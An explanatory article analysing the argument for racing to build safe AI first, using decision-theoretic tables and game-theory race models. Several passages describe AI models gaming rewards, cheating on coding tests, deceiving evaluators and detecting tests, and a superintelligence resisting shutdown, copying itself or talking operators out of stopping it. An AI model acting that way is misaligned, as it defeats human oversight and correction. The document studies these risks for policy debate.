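# Belief that alignment is solvable as a reason to race to build safe AI first

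## What is the argument for building safe AI first?

The safe-first argument is that a careful developer should build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before a careless one does. Its proponents fear the technology and conclude that they should build it quickly. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, gave an example of this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), an essay that otherwise argues for slower progress. He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the world, partly because projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?*, 2026).

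On this view, the danger of AI depends on who builds it, so it matters who builds it first. Others conclude from the same danger that rivals should hold back together. The disagreement depends on a few assumptions, and the people who rely on them seldom state them all.

### A danger that rivals share

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, so that it stays under human control. Developers train modern systems in large part by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than programming in goals directly, and the rewards only approximate what they want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Matthew Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, describes what can go wrong. Capable systems find unintended ways to collect the reward, and some knowingly break rules to do it. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training,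 so a system that passed its tests may act quite differently once people rely on it. Testing has also become less informative, because the newest models can often detect when they are being tested.

If such failures go far enough, the result is loss of control, in which advanced AI acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligence could do harm without hating anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a system with slightly wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and keep people from switching it off. It might copy itself across the internet or talk its operators out of shutting it down. Rendall and colleagues do not treat any of this as certain. They cite a 2023 survey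 in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

The United States and China are rivals, but such a catastrophe would cross borders, and neither country gains from an AI that obeys nobody. The common-enemy argument holds that a danger to all rivals gives them a reason to hold back together. The economics writer Noah Smith reasons roughly this way in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) when he says that someone needs to make China "properly scared" as well. China already shows signs of concern. Its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called in September 2026 for a "comprehensive security barrier" for AI. The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh argues in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that both countries have reasons to want stronger governance.

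### The argument in six premises

The safe-first argument begins from the same danger. Written out in full, with "we" standing for whoever is making it, it runs:

1. Advanced AI is coming, whether or not we build it.
2. It is dangerous if its developer is careless.
3. A careful developer can keep it under control.
4. We are more careful than our rival.
5. Being first lets us be careful.
6. Whoever builds it first can protect everyone from careless developers who come later.

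Therefore we should build it first.

The argument works only if dangerous AI is coming regardless of what we do. If our own work brought it about, the safe course would be to stay out. Forecasts give some support to the idea that it is coming. The 2,778 experts in the 2023 survey put even odds on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect this within a decade. But these forecasts already factor in the work of everyone now racing to build AI, so we can't infer from them what would happen if some of those developers stopped. Amodei's answer is that they will not all stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

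An engineer on the other side of the supposed race reasons similarly, though about his job rather than human survival. In a post that Irene Zhang translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models would still develop and end his career anyway. This reasoning is partly self-fulfilling, because developers who carry on in the belief that others will carry on give those others another reason to do so.

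The safe-first argument differs from common-enemy logic in its third premise, that a careful developer can keep advanced AI under control. If that premise is false, it makes no difference which laboratory builds the AI, and the only thing left to recommend is restraint, which means stopping, slowing or limiting development. If it is true, the choice of builder may decide whether the catastrophe happens. David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls the resulting motive "benevolent preemption". In Tan's model, the extra incentive to go first equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the gap between one's own chance of building AI safely and the rival's. A worse catastrophe therefore gives a developer who believes it is the safer builder more reason to hurry, whereas common-enemy logic predicts more caution. The extra incentive disappears if neither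 side can control AI or if both can do it equally well.

Amodei wrote in November that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that he has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The complaint seems partly fair. Amodei does name things that affect the risk, including how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. These are good reasons to think that careful developers run less risk than careless ones, but they don't show how much risk remains when a developer does everything right, which is what matters for superintelligence.

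The argument for building safe AI first requires a developer to be better than its rivals at keeping a superintelligence under control, but a developer's claim to be more careful may be about other risks. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that his company had found it could reduce risks through careful testing and controls, while DeepSeek's models showed the same risks without the safeguards. In that passage, Clark was talking about misuse, such as help with biological weapons. A company may be much better than its rival at stopping a chatbot from answering dangerous questions and no better at controlling a superintelligence.

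Hurrying can make room for caution by building a lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. A developer with a year's lead can use part of it for safety work, while one that is level with a rival loses its place by pausing. Amodei said in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the United States and China are neck and neck at every stage, it makes rational sense for both to keep pushing.

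The last premise is the easiest to forget. A careless rival's system still arrives a year or two after the first safe one, and it is just as dangerous unless the first builder has used that time to guard against it. Amodei suggests that well-made AI systems will be among the best tools for defending against badly made ones. A more drastic possibility is that the first builder gains a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and uses it to forbid further attempts. Anyone relying on this to protect the world from careless AI needs the same power that a would-be conqueror needs.

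### Other reasons to race

This overlap is one reason it is hard to tell from the outside why anyone is racing. The safe-first argument is only one motive, and probably not the most common one.

Many people want the power or wealth that AI may bring. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, has nothing to do with alignment. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks too many AI developers want to race. He rejects the common picture in which they would all like to slow down but feel forced to race, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2025. If he is right, proving that a rival is careful, or that everyone would be safer going slowly, will not persuade these developers to slow down.

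Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, identifies four premises in the separate case for seeking national power through AI: AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage; it would be good for the United States to have that advantage; the United States can get it soon enough to justify the expense; and trying to get it remains the country's best option even after rivals react. None of these premises concerns whether anyone can align the AI. People who make this case assume that the winner will be able to use what it has built.

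Another motive in the same passage of Amodei's essay is fear of a rival that controls its AI well. Even if the Chinese projects avoid the alignment risks, he argues, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that in Chinese hands it will stay an obedient instrument of the state. But the two claims are compatible, because the rival may either fail to control its AI, which is bad for everyone, or succeed, which is bad for its enemies. The passage does not clearly separate these two reasons for staying ahead, so a reader who accepts one may think he has accepted both.

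Chinese researchers can have the same fear in reverse. In the post that Zhang translates, Liu wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He objected to who would get to use it, so he would presumably still object if Anthropic's alignment work succeeded completely.

If someone published an inexpensive method that makes any AI system do what its developer intends, and everyone adopted it, the safe-first reason for racing would disappear because there would be no careless developers left to beat. Those who want money or power would still have their reason to race. Those who fear a rival's intentions would, if anything, have more to worry about, because the rival's AI would now do what the rival intends.

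The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar distinction in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5 came out. He observes that nobody "won" electricity, cars or computers in a way that changed the balance of power. A few people got rich, and every developed country ended up with the technology. He gives two reasons why AI might be different. First, if unaligned AI could destroy humanity at some point, companies that care about alignment might want to reach that point before companies that don't. Second, AI might improve itself so fast that a lead of, say, six months becomes a lead of centuries.

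Alexander thought the alignment reason for racing was academic at the time, because nobody knew how to align AI. If some group did work it out, he would want that group to win, but he would prefer that everybody cooperate in using its solution. This is a useful correction to the safe-first argument, because the discoverer of an alignment method can share it, unlike a decisive strategic advantage. He has less patience with people who dismiss alignment because they think AI is just another technology, yet refuse to spend time on it because losing the race would be a disaster. If AI is like electricity, there is no race to lose, and if winning is so important, then alignment matters enormously too.

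Alexander doubted that AI would soon enter a loop of improving itself, but Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, had begun across the industry. That weakens Alexander's comparison with cars and electricity. It doesn't by itself strengthen the argument for building safe AI first, because a very fast loop would also leave developers little time to correct one system before the next arrived.

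Amodei does not accept the safe-first label. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means setting an example that other companies feel pressure to follow, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But his September remark about China depends on the same assumption as the safe-first argument, that some developers are more careful than others.

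### Four meanings of "solvable"

The third premise is that a careful developer can control advanced AI. People often defend it by saying that alignment is solvable, which can express at least four beliefs, some much stronger than others.

The weakest claim is that alignment is solvable in principle, meaning that some method exists and people could find it given enough time. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that the problem "increasingly looks solvable", even though several earlier models had cheated on coding tests or deceived their evaluators. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him saying that being solvable doesn't mean the problem has been solved, and that people still have to do the work.

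A stronger belief is that alignment is solvable before superintelligence arrives. This adds a deadline, probably a hard one, because people may get no chance to correct a superintelligence that resists them. Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger is fairly content with present models but worried about the deadline. He judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. In September 2026, in a post that Smith reproduces, he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

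A developer may also believe that it in particular can solve alignment. This belief is partly about talent and partly about character, because a company that knows a method must also be willing to pay for it. It also invites self-flattery, since rival developers can each believe they are the safest but cannot all be right. Tan writes that Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI have each justified their own acceleration by a belief that they are more competent at safety.

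Under the safe-first argument, a careful developer should race, so the argument depends on the strongest version of the belief, which is that alignment is solvable while racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing involves a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. A developer may therefore be right that it could align a superintelligence but wrong that it could do so with a rival three months behind.

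Suppose a researcher thinks her laboratory is good enough to work out how to align a superintelligence, but needs four more years to do it. She also expects an all-out race to produce superintelligence in two years, so she doesn't think her laboratory can solve alignment while racing. Her belief that alignment is solvable gives her a reason to want two more years, but no reason to go faster. If her laboratory's speed is part of what makes the race so short, that belief is a reason to slow down.

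Amodei wrote in November 2026 that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the same paragraph he said that developers now need to slow down, although he still wants democracies to stay ahead. According to Transformer, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment can be reduced to 7% with significant investment in safety work and the political will for international coordination. In his view, the size of the risk depends heavily on how much effort goes into reducing it. His 7% estimate assumes that governments are willing to cooperate, so it doesn't show that the risk would be as low in a race.

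## Does a shared danger lead to restraint only if nobody can control AI?

Someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed can still have good reason to hold back in the face of a shared danger, even though the safe-first argument for racing needs the premise that a careful developer can control advanced AI. Being sure that alignment will fail doesn't always lead to restraint either, because someone who believes this may find that holding back doesn't help.

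A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose a country is deciding whether to race a single rival to superintelligence. It thinks its own AI would stay under control with probability p, and the rival's with probability q. The first AI to reach superintelligence determines the outcome for everyone. Either side could finish first, and its AI could stay under control or not, so there are four possible outcomes. The country puts a value on each.

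| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It builds a superintelligence and controls it | W = 100 |
| The rival builds a superintelligence and controls it | L = 0 |
| Both hold back | R = 50 |
| Whoever builds it loses control | −D |

The result depends mostly on D. Setting D at 100 means that losing control would be exactly as bad as winning would be good. Many people would pick a much larger number because loss of control could mean human extinction. Some of the examples below use 1,000.

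### If the rival holds back

If the country holds back too, it gets R. If it races, it is sure to finish first, and it then gets W with probability p or −D with probability 1 − p. Racing is the better choice only if

p > (R + D) / (W + D).

The threshold is 0.75 when D is 100 and about 0.95 when D is 1,000. A country that gives itself a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence believes that alignment is solvable and that its own engineers can solve it. But if it also thinks loss of control is ten times as bad as winning is good, it should hold back, because a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 100, which is more than it can expect to gain by winning.

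L does not appear in this formula, so however terrible it would be for the rival to win, that is no reason to race against a rival that is holding back. It is a reason to want inspections, because the rival might stop holding back.

A philosophy teacher works through a similar game in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The post sets the value of mutual restraint at zero. Even so, neither side gains by breaking a pause if the risk of catastrophe is above 50% and catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, assuming a 15% risk from racing.

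These results depend heavily on how much someone wants to win. A commenter on the post objected that the prize could be larger than the loss, because the winner might be able to use the resources of the whole reachable universe for whatever they value. The commenter added that a leader who expects to die of old age might gain a great deal from a superintelligence that arrives soon. If W is 1,000 and D is only 100, the threshold falls to about 0.14, and a leader with those values would break a pause even while expecting to lose control. The decision therefore depends on the leader's values as well as their beliefs about alignment, and the calculation can't show that those values are wrong.

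Other worries about AI can make restraint more attractive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). The paper points out that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, misuse and instability between states, so people unworried by misalignment might support it. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants can cause all of these harms, so they reduce the value of winning. With D at 100, a fall in W from 100 to 60 raises the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.94.

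### If the rival races anyway

If the rival is going to race whatever happens, holding back leaves it to build superintelligence alone. Suppose at first that rushing makes nobody's AI less safe. Then racing is better whenever

p(W + D) > q(L + D).

The odds of winning drop out of the comparison, because racing changes the outcome only if the country wins.

For a very pessimistic country, with p at 0.1, q at 0.05 and D at 100, winning the race is worth −80 and leaving it to its rival is worth −95. A leader who expects catastrophe nine times out of ten can therefore race without contradicting herself if the rival won't stop, though racing can be a poor choice if the rival would. Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* ranks cooperation first and victory for the more careful side second, which makes sense for the same reason.

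With these values, the country should race even if it is the less safe of the two, as long as p is more than half of q, because it would much rather win than lose. Under the pure safe-first argument, where it doesn't care who wins and wants only to avoid losing control, it should race only if p is higher than q. With D at 1,000, the fear of losing control outweighs most of the desire to win, so p has to be at least 91% of q.

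The calculation so far assumes that rushing doesn't lower either side's chance of control, which is hard to believe. Suppose a race multiplies both sides' chances by r, so r = 0.5 halves them. The country thinks p would be 0.8 and q would be 0.5 without a race, and it has an even chance of winning one. With D at 100, racing is worth 105r − 100. Holding back is worth −50, because the rival then has nobody to beat and can take its time, which keeps q at 0.5. Racing is better only if r is above about 0.48.

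Rushing could halve everyone's chance of control and the country would still narrowly prefer to race. With D at 1,000, it can tolerate a smaller reduction, and racing is the better choice only if r is above about 0.72. The country is much better at alignment than its rival in this example, but that may not justify a race that makes both of them worse at it.

The example favors restraint by assuming that the rival would slow down once the country dropped out. A rival chasing profits, or worried about a third competitor, might rush just as fast. In that case, dropping out would not make the country safer, and the simpler comparison, in which rushing adds no danger, would give the right answer.

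### If nobody can control it

Now let p and q both be zero, so that any superintelligence escapes its makers. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, calls this a "suicide race" in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, he writes, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. A country that races while its rival holds back gets −D instead of 50. If the rival is racing, the country gets −D whatever it does, so dropping out helps only if the rival drops out too.

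Tegmark was criticising the entente strategy, Amodei's proposal that democracies use a lead in AI to gain military superiority. He thinks it virtually guarantees that China will race as well and that both sides will cut corners on safety. His main claim is that people are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to working out how to control it. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans.

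One reason he gives is that most alignment work trains language models not to say bad things, when the aim should be models that don't want bad things. He compares the current approach to training a Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with long-term memory, databases and other tools, and he thinks research on aligning such hybrids has barely started. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He thinks companies that claim to have a secret plan are lying, because even a company that loses the race is better off if the winner can control its AI, so it would have reason to share a plan that worked.

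One commenter replied that sketches of such plans already existed. Another proposed a plan that relied on training a system on large amounts of data about human values before it became too capable to correct. Tegmark answered that this plan contained no proofs and no numerical limits on the risk like those regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear reactors. It is reasonable to demand these before anyone builds a superintelligence, but their absence doesn't show that p is close to zero, since a system might turn out to be controllable even if nobody had proved it beforehand.

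Tegmark doesn't say that control is impossible either. He would let companies release AGI once they could show that it met safety standards, much as regulators approve a drug after trials. Until then he wants countries to keep developing "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for particular purposes, such as medicine or safer driving. Tool AI makes restraint more valuable in the calculation. If R is 80 instead of 50, the threshold for breaking a pause with D at 100 rises from 0.75 to 0.9. His proposal could therefore appeal to someone who thinks he is far too gloomy about alignment. Another commenter pointed out that a controllable assistant can help somebody build an uncontrollable one, and Tegmark accepted that safety standards would have to ban fully unrestricted assistants.

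Tegmark was also asked a harder question, what the United States should do if China were clearly trying to build AGI as fast as possible. He replied that each country would abstain on its own, out of self-interest, because neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party gains by letting a domestic company build something that will disempower it. This is right for a country that puts p at zero, since it gives up nothing by abstaining. But American restraint would not protect Americans from a Chinese AI that escaped. Tegmark's answer depends on China's leaders reaching the same conclusion he has, so it doesn't address what the United States should do if they don't.

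Another commenter thought that Amodei probably fears permanent authoritarian rule more than loss of control. Someone who considers a rival's victory as bad as extinction would set L at −D. Against a determined rival, that person should race if there is any chance of winning and keeping control, so the prospect of a suicide race deters them only if p is exactly zero.

### The case for an enforced ban

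Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI come closest to saying that nobody can control AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence will kill everyone if anyone builds it "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*). That qualification leaves open that people could one day align a superintelligence with methods and knowledge they don't yet have.

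Yudkowsky and Soares answer the safe-first argument in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of their book's online supplement. They write that people normally solve problems like alignment by trial and error, but a superintelligence leaves no room for error. The operators at Chernobyl, they argue, were better placed than AI researchers are, because physicists understood the reactor and the operators had a safety manual, even though they ignored it. They also argue that an AI doesn't simply take on the preferences of the people who build it. Since researchers have "almost no chance of success" at alignment, they conclude, it doesn't matter whether good or bad people build the AI.

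If this is correct, the safe-first argument fails completely and restraint by one country would save nobody, so Yudkowsky and Soares ask for much more. According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, they want governments to monitor powerful computers, forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight, and make AI research a crime. An international coalition would sabotage data centres that broke the rules. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page of the supplement, they accept that enforcement may require military force and even war.

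They don't think it would often come to that. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would fear for their own lives, and so would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons, but it has not used them against its enemies. And if the United States, China, Russia and other powers made clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival, even a leader who disagreed would probably not risk it.

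A ban therefore does not need everyone to agree about alignment. Consider a confident country with p at 0.9 and D at 100, for which breaking a pause is worth 80 and keeping it is worth 50. If the country is sure to lose more than 30 as punishment for breaking the pause, it will keep the pause without changing its mind about anything. But the ban does need a group of countries powerful enough to punish the others and frightened enough to do it.

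### How much depends on near-certainty?

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares most often reject their confidence. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. Rendall and colleagues, who themselves oppose racing, quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, in which she found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

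The blog post *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts numbers on the complaint. It lists five ways catastrophe might be avoided: nobody builds superintelligence (10%), present training methods turn out to be good enough (70%), researchers find better ones if they aren't (70%), a frightening accident makes people shut everything down first (roughly even odds), or the AI is unable to kill everyone (20%). Each figure assumes that the other escapes have failed. By multiplying the chances of failure, the post arrives at a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Even a pessimist who thought each of the five stages 90% likely to go wrong would get only a 59% chance that all of them do.

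A commenter objected that errors in such estimates tend to be correlated. Someone who is wrong about present training methods may be wrong about future ones for the same reason. If the five stages were perfectly correlated, the pessimist's answer would be 90%. This objection seriously weakens the 2.6% figure, but it doesn't restore near-certainty. No one has found a reliable way to choose between these numbers.

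The case for restraint depends on whether the choice makes a difference. The table again assumes that the rival is willing to hold back and that R is half of W. It shows how bad loss of control has to be, compared with how good winning is, before holding back is the better choice.

| Chance of losing control if the country builds superintelligence | Restraint is better if loss of control is at least this many times as bad as winning is good |
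|---|---|
| 40% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 4 |
| 3% | about 16 |
| 1% | 49 |

The blogger's 2.6% estimate rises to about 3% if we assume that someone builds superintelligence. At that level, restraint is right for anyone who thinks losing control would be at least 16 times as bad as winning would be good. People who regard human extinction as incomparably worse than coming second to China easily meet that condition, but it may be harder to meet for those who expect a controlled superintelligence to cure ageing.

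Yudkowsky and Soares concede more than they need to. They imagine a government that sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and they allow that some state "might be reckless enough to try it". With the values in the table, even that government should hold back by its own standards if it thinks extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of theirs, makes the same point with an analogy in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If a plane had a one-in-ten chance of crashing, you would stop your family from boarding it. If it were the only plane out of a war zone, you might let them board, but you would be desperate to find another way out. Racing is like boarding the first plane if the rival would stop, and like boarding the second if it won't.

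Bensinger was answering the philosopher William MacAskill, who had criticized the book. MacAskill replied that he does take the risk seriously and put the chance of an AI takeover at somewhere between 1% and 40%. He wants to try everything that might help, including ways to slow AI down, but he objects to treating a global moratorium as the only thing that could make a difference. He says he knows nobody who holds that view and puts the chance of ruin at 10%. His objection seems right, because the table compares only racing and mutual restraint. At a 10% risk, some third policy, such as a slower pace with far more safety research, could easily be better than both.

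It is also harder to justify risking war to enforce a ban when alignment has a moderate chance of success. Suppose enforcing a ban is so dangerous that it lowers the value of restraint from 50 to −50. If D is 100, a country should then prefer the ban to building superintelligence itself only when p is below 0.25. If D is 1,000, it should prefer the ban when p is below about 0.86. Someone who gives alignment a fair chance can therefore still support an enforced ban, but only if they think loss of control is much worse than a serious danger of war.

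Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, complained to Bensinger that the book defends its strongest claim when much weaker ones are enough to guide decisions. Bensinger did not disagree about what matters for policy, and said that agreement on slowing down was "overwhelmingly more important" to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or higher. A LessWrong *Book Review* would put "probably" before "dies" in the book's title but otherwise agrees with it.

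### What the belief changes

Many people who favour restraint don't believe that AI is uncontrollable. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but should delay it until 2040 so the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take no position on how likely loss of control is, but still conclude that states should cooperate.

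Tegmark used the 2025 statement to divide the AI safety community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race. He invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign it, and none did. But *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* reproduces a post in which his reasons for not racing include tyranny as well as loss of control. Serious risk also doesn't always lead to restraint. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports efforts to hold AI back, but warns that the downsides of the realistic options could come to outweigh the benefits, even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

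Restraint doesn't require the belief that nobody can control AI, because a small chance of a terrible loss can outweigh a large chance of winning. Nor does that belief guarantee restraint, because a country or company that expects its rivals to destroy the world anyway saves nothing by stopping, and may as well collect the profits in the meantime. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty describes the race as a coordination problem, in which nobody wants to build a machine that goes rogue, but each side needs to know that the others will stop.

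The belief does change how easily an agreement holds. If both countries are sure that a superintelligence would escape, neither expects to gain by building one in secret or fears that the other will build and control one. They still have to guard against mistakes and against anyone who thinks it could be controlled. Countries that think control is likely are tempted to cheat, so they need much better inspections.

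An agreement to pause also becomes more fragile as alignment research improves. Suppose two countries both have D at 1,000 and p at 0.9, and have agreed to pause. Each does better by keeping the agreement. Then one of them finds a better alignment method, and its estimate of p rises to 0.97. That is above the threshold of about 0.95, so it now does better by breaking the pause and accepting a 3% chance of catastrophe for everyone. The other country can foresee this and may break the pause first, before it knows whether the method works.

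## What do models of risky races predict?

A developer's chance of keeping AI under control depends partly on how much it is willing to spend on safety, and a close rival gives it a reason to spend less. Game theorists have modeled this choice. The racers in their models want to win but also to avoid a disaster, and how careful they are depends on what they expect each other to do.

### Trading safety for speed

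In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out an early model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is set at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

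Subtracting safety from capability is a simple way to represent the safety tax, the time, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety because skill mostly decides the race. When µ is close to zero, the winner is whoever takes the fewest precautions, so no team takes any.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

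In the first case, two bitter rivals (e = 1 and µ = 2) don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by half that amount, but it also adds risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams. Here s = 1, so both teams take full precautions and there is no disaster.

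Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Weaker teams take more risk because they are less likely to win if they are careful. In this example, a team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75.

Finally, suppose both teams know everything, so the team at 1.5 knows its rival is at 1.2. If it keeps its safety at 0.75, it scores 0.75, and the rival can beat that while still taking some precautions. So the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 1.2. The rival can match that only by taking no precautions.

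| What the teams know | Safety chosen by a team at 1.5 that faces a rival at 1.2 | Chance of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Their own capability | 0.75 | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 42% |

Knowing the rival's position isn't always harmful in this model. If the rival were at 0.3, the leader would see that it had nothing to fear and would take full precautions. But near-ties are common and dangerous enough that this knowledge raises the average risk.

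Enmity between teams greatly increases the risk of disaster. If two teams know each other's capabilities, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. Adding competitors usually raises the risk too. If enmity is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams and 60% with five.

The model assumes, very optimistically, that any team can build a perfectly safe AI by choosing s = 1, and that every team knows this. Disasters happen only because teams won't accept the slowdown that safety requires while a rival is close. Two teams that are both certain alignment is solvable can therefore still race into a 42% chance of disaster.

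### When knowing more makes a race safer

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). Their two states face the same choice between safety and performance, but a state that is behind may still win. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous.

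Luck also affects whether knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race riskier. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. They expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because everyone can then see how resources turn into progress. If AI advances mainly because developers spend more on methods that already work, the older warning that public knowledge increases risk may still apply.

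Not knowing how far a rival has got can drive a race. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building one. Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein in 1947 as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser can cause a disaster too, and find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's carelessness matters. Each state still bears the full burden of its own precautions, but they no longer protect it from the other side's mistakes. This weakens the safe-first argument, which depends on the winner being able to stop careless latecomers.

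### Safer methods can make racers bolder

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, shows how better safety methods can make a race more dangerous. Two players gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance. In each period they can wait, deploy a powerful version of the technology, or deploy a weaker version that they understand better. A safety improvement makes a given version less dangerous, but it also makes players more willing to use the powerful one. This second effect, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation, can outweigh the first.

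For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to a developer, losing to a rival whose AI works is worth 40, and a disaster is worth 0. The developer can deploy a cautious system, with a 5% risk of disaster and a 50% chance of winning if there is no disaster, or a reckless one, with a 40% risk of disaster and a 90% chance of winning if there is none. The cautious system has an expected value of 66.5 and the reckless one 56.4, so the developer deploys the cautious one.

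Then researchers find a method that halves the reckless system's risk of disaster, to 20%. That system is now worth 75.2, so the developer switches to it, and the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 20%. Any improvement that leaves the reckless system's risk between 5% and about 29% raises the risk of disaster in the same way. A method that cut the reckless system's risk to 2% would make everyone safer. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where further improvements always reduce the total risk once the technology is safe enough.

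In the model, safety research is more reliably useful between bitter enemies. If losing is worth 0 instead of 40, the developer in the example chooses the reckless system, which is worth 54, over the cautious one, which is worth 47.5, even before the new safety method is available. The developer can't respond to the method by becoming more reckless, so the risk falls from 40% to 20%. But enmity itself never reduces the danger in the model.

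A developer becomes bolder when it believes a method works, whether or not it does. If the developer with moderate enmity thinks the new method has cut the risk to 20% when it has done nothing, the true risk rises from 5% to 40%. Misplaced confidence in alignment is therefore worse than having no new method.

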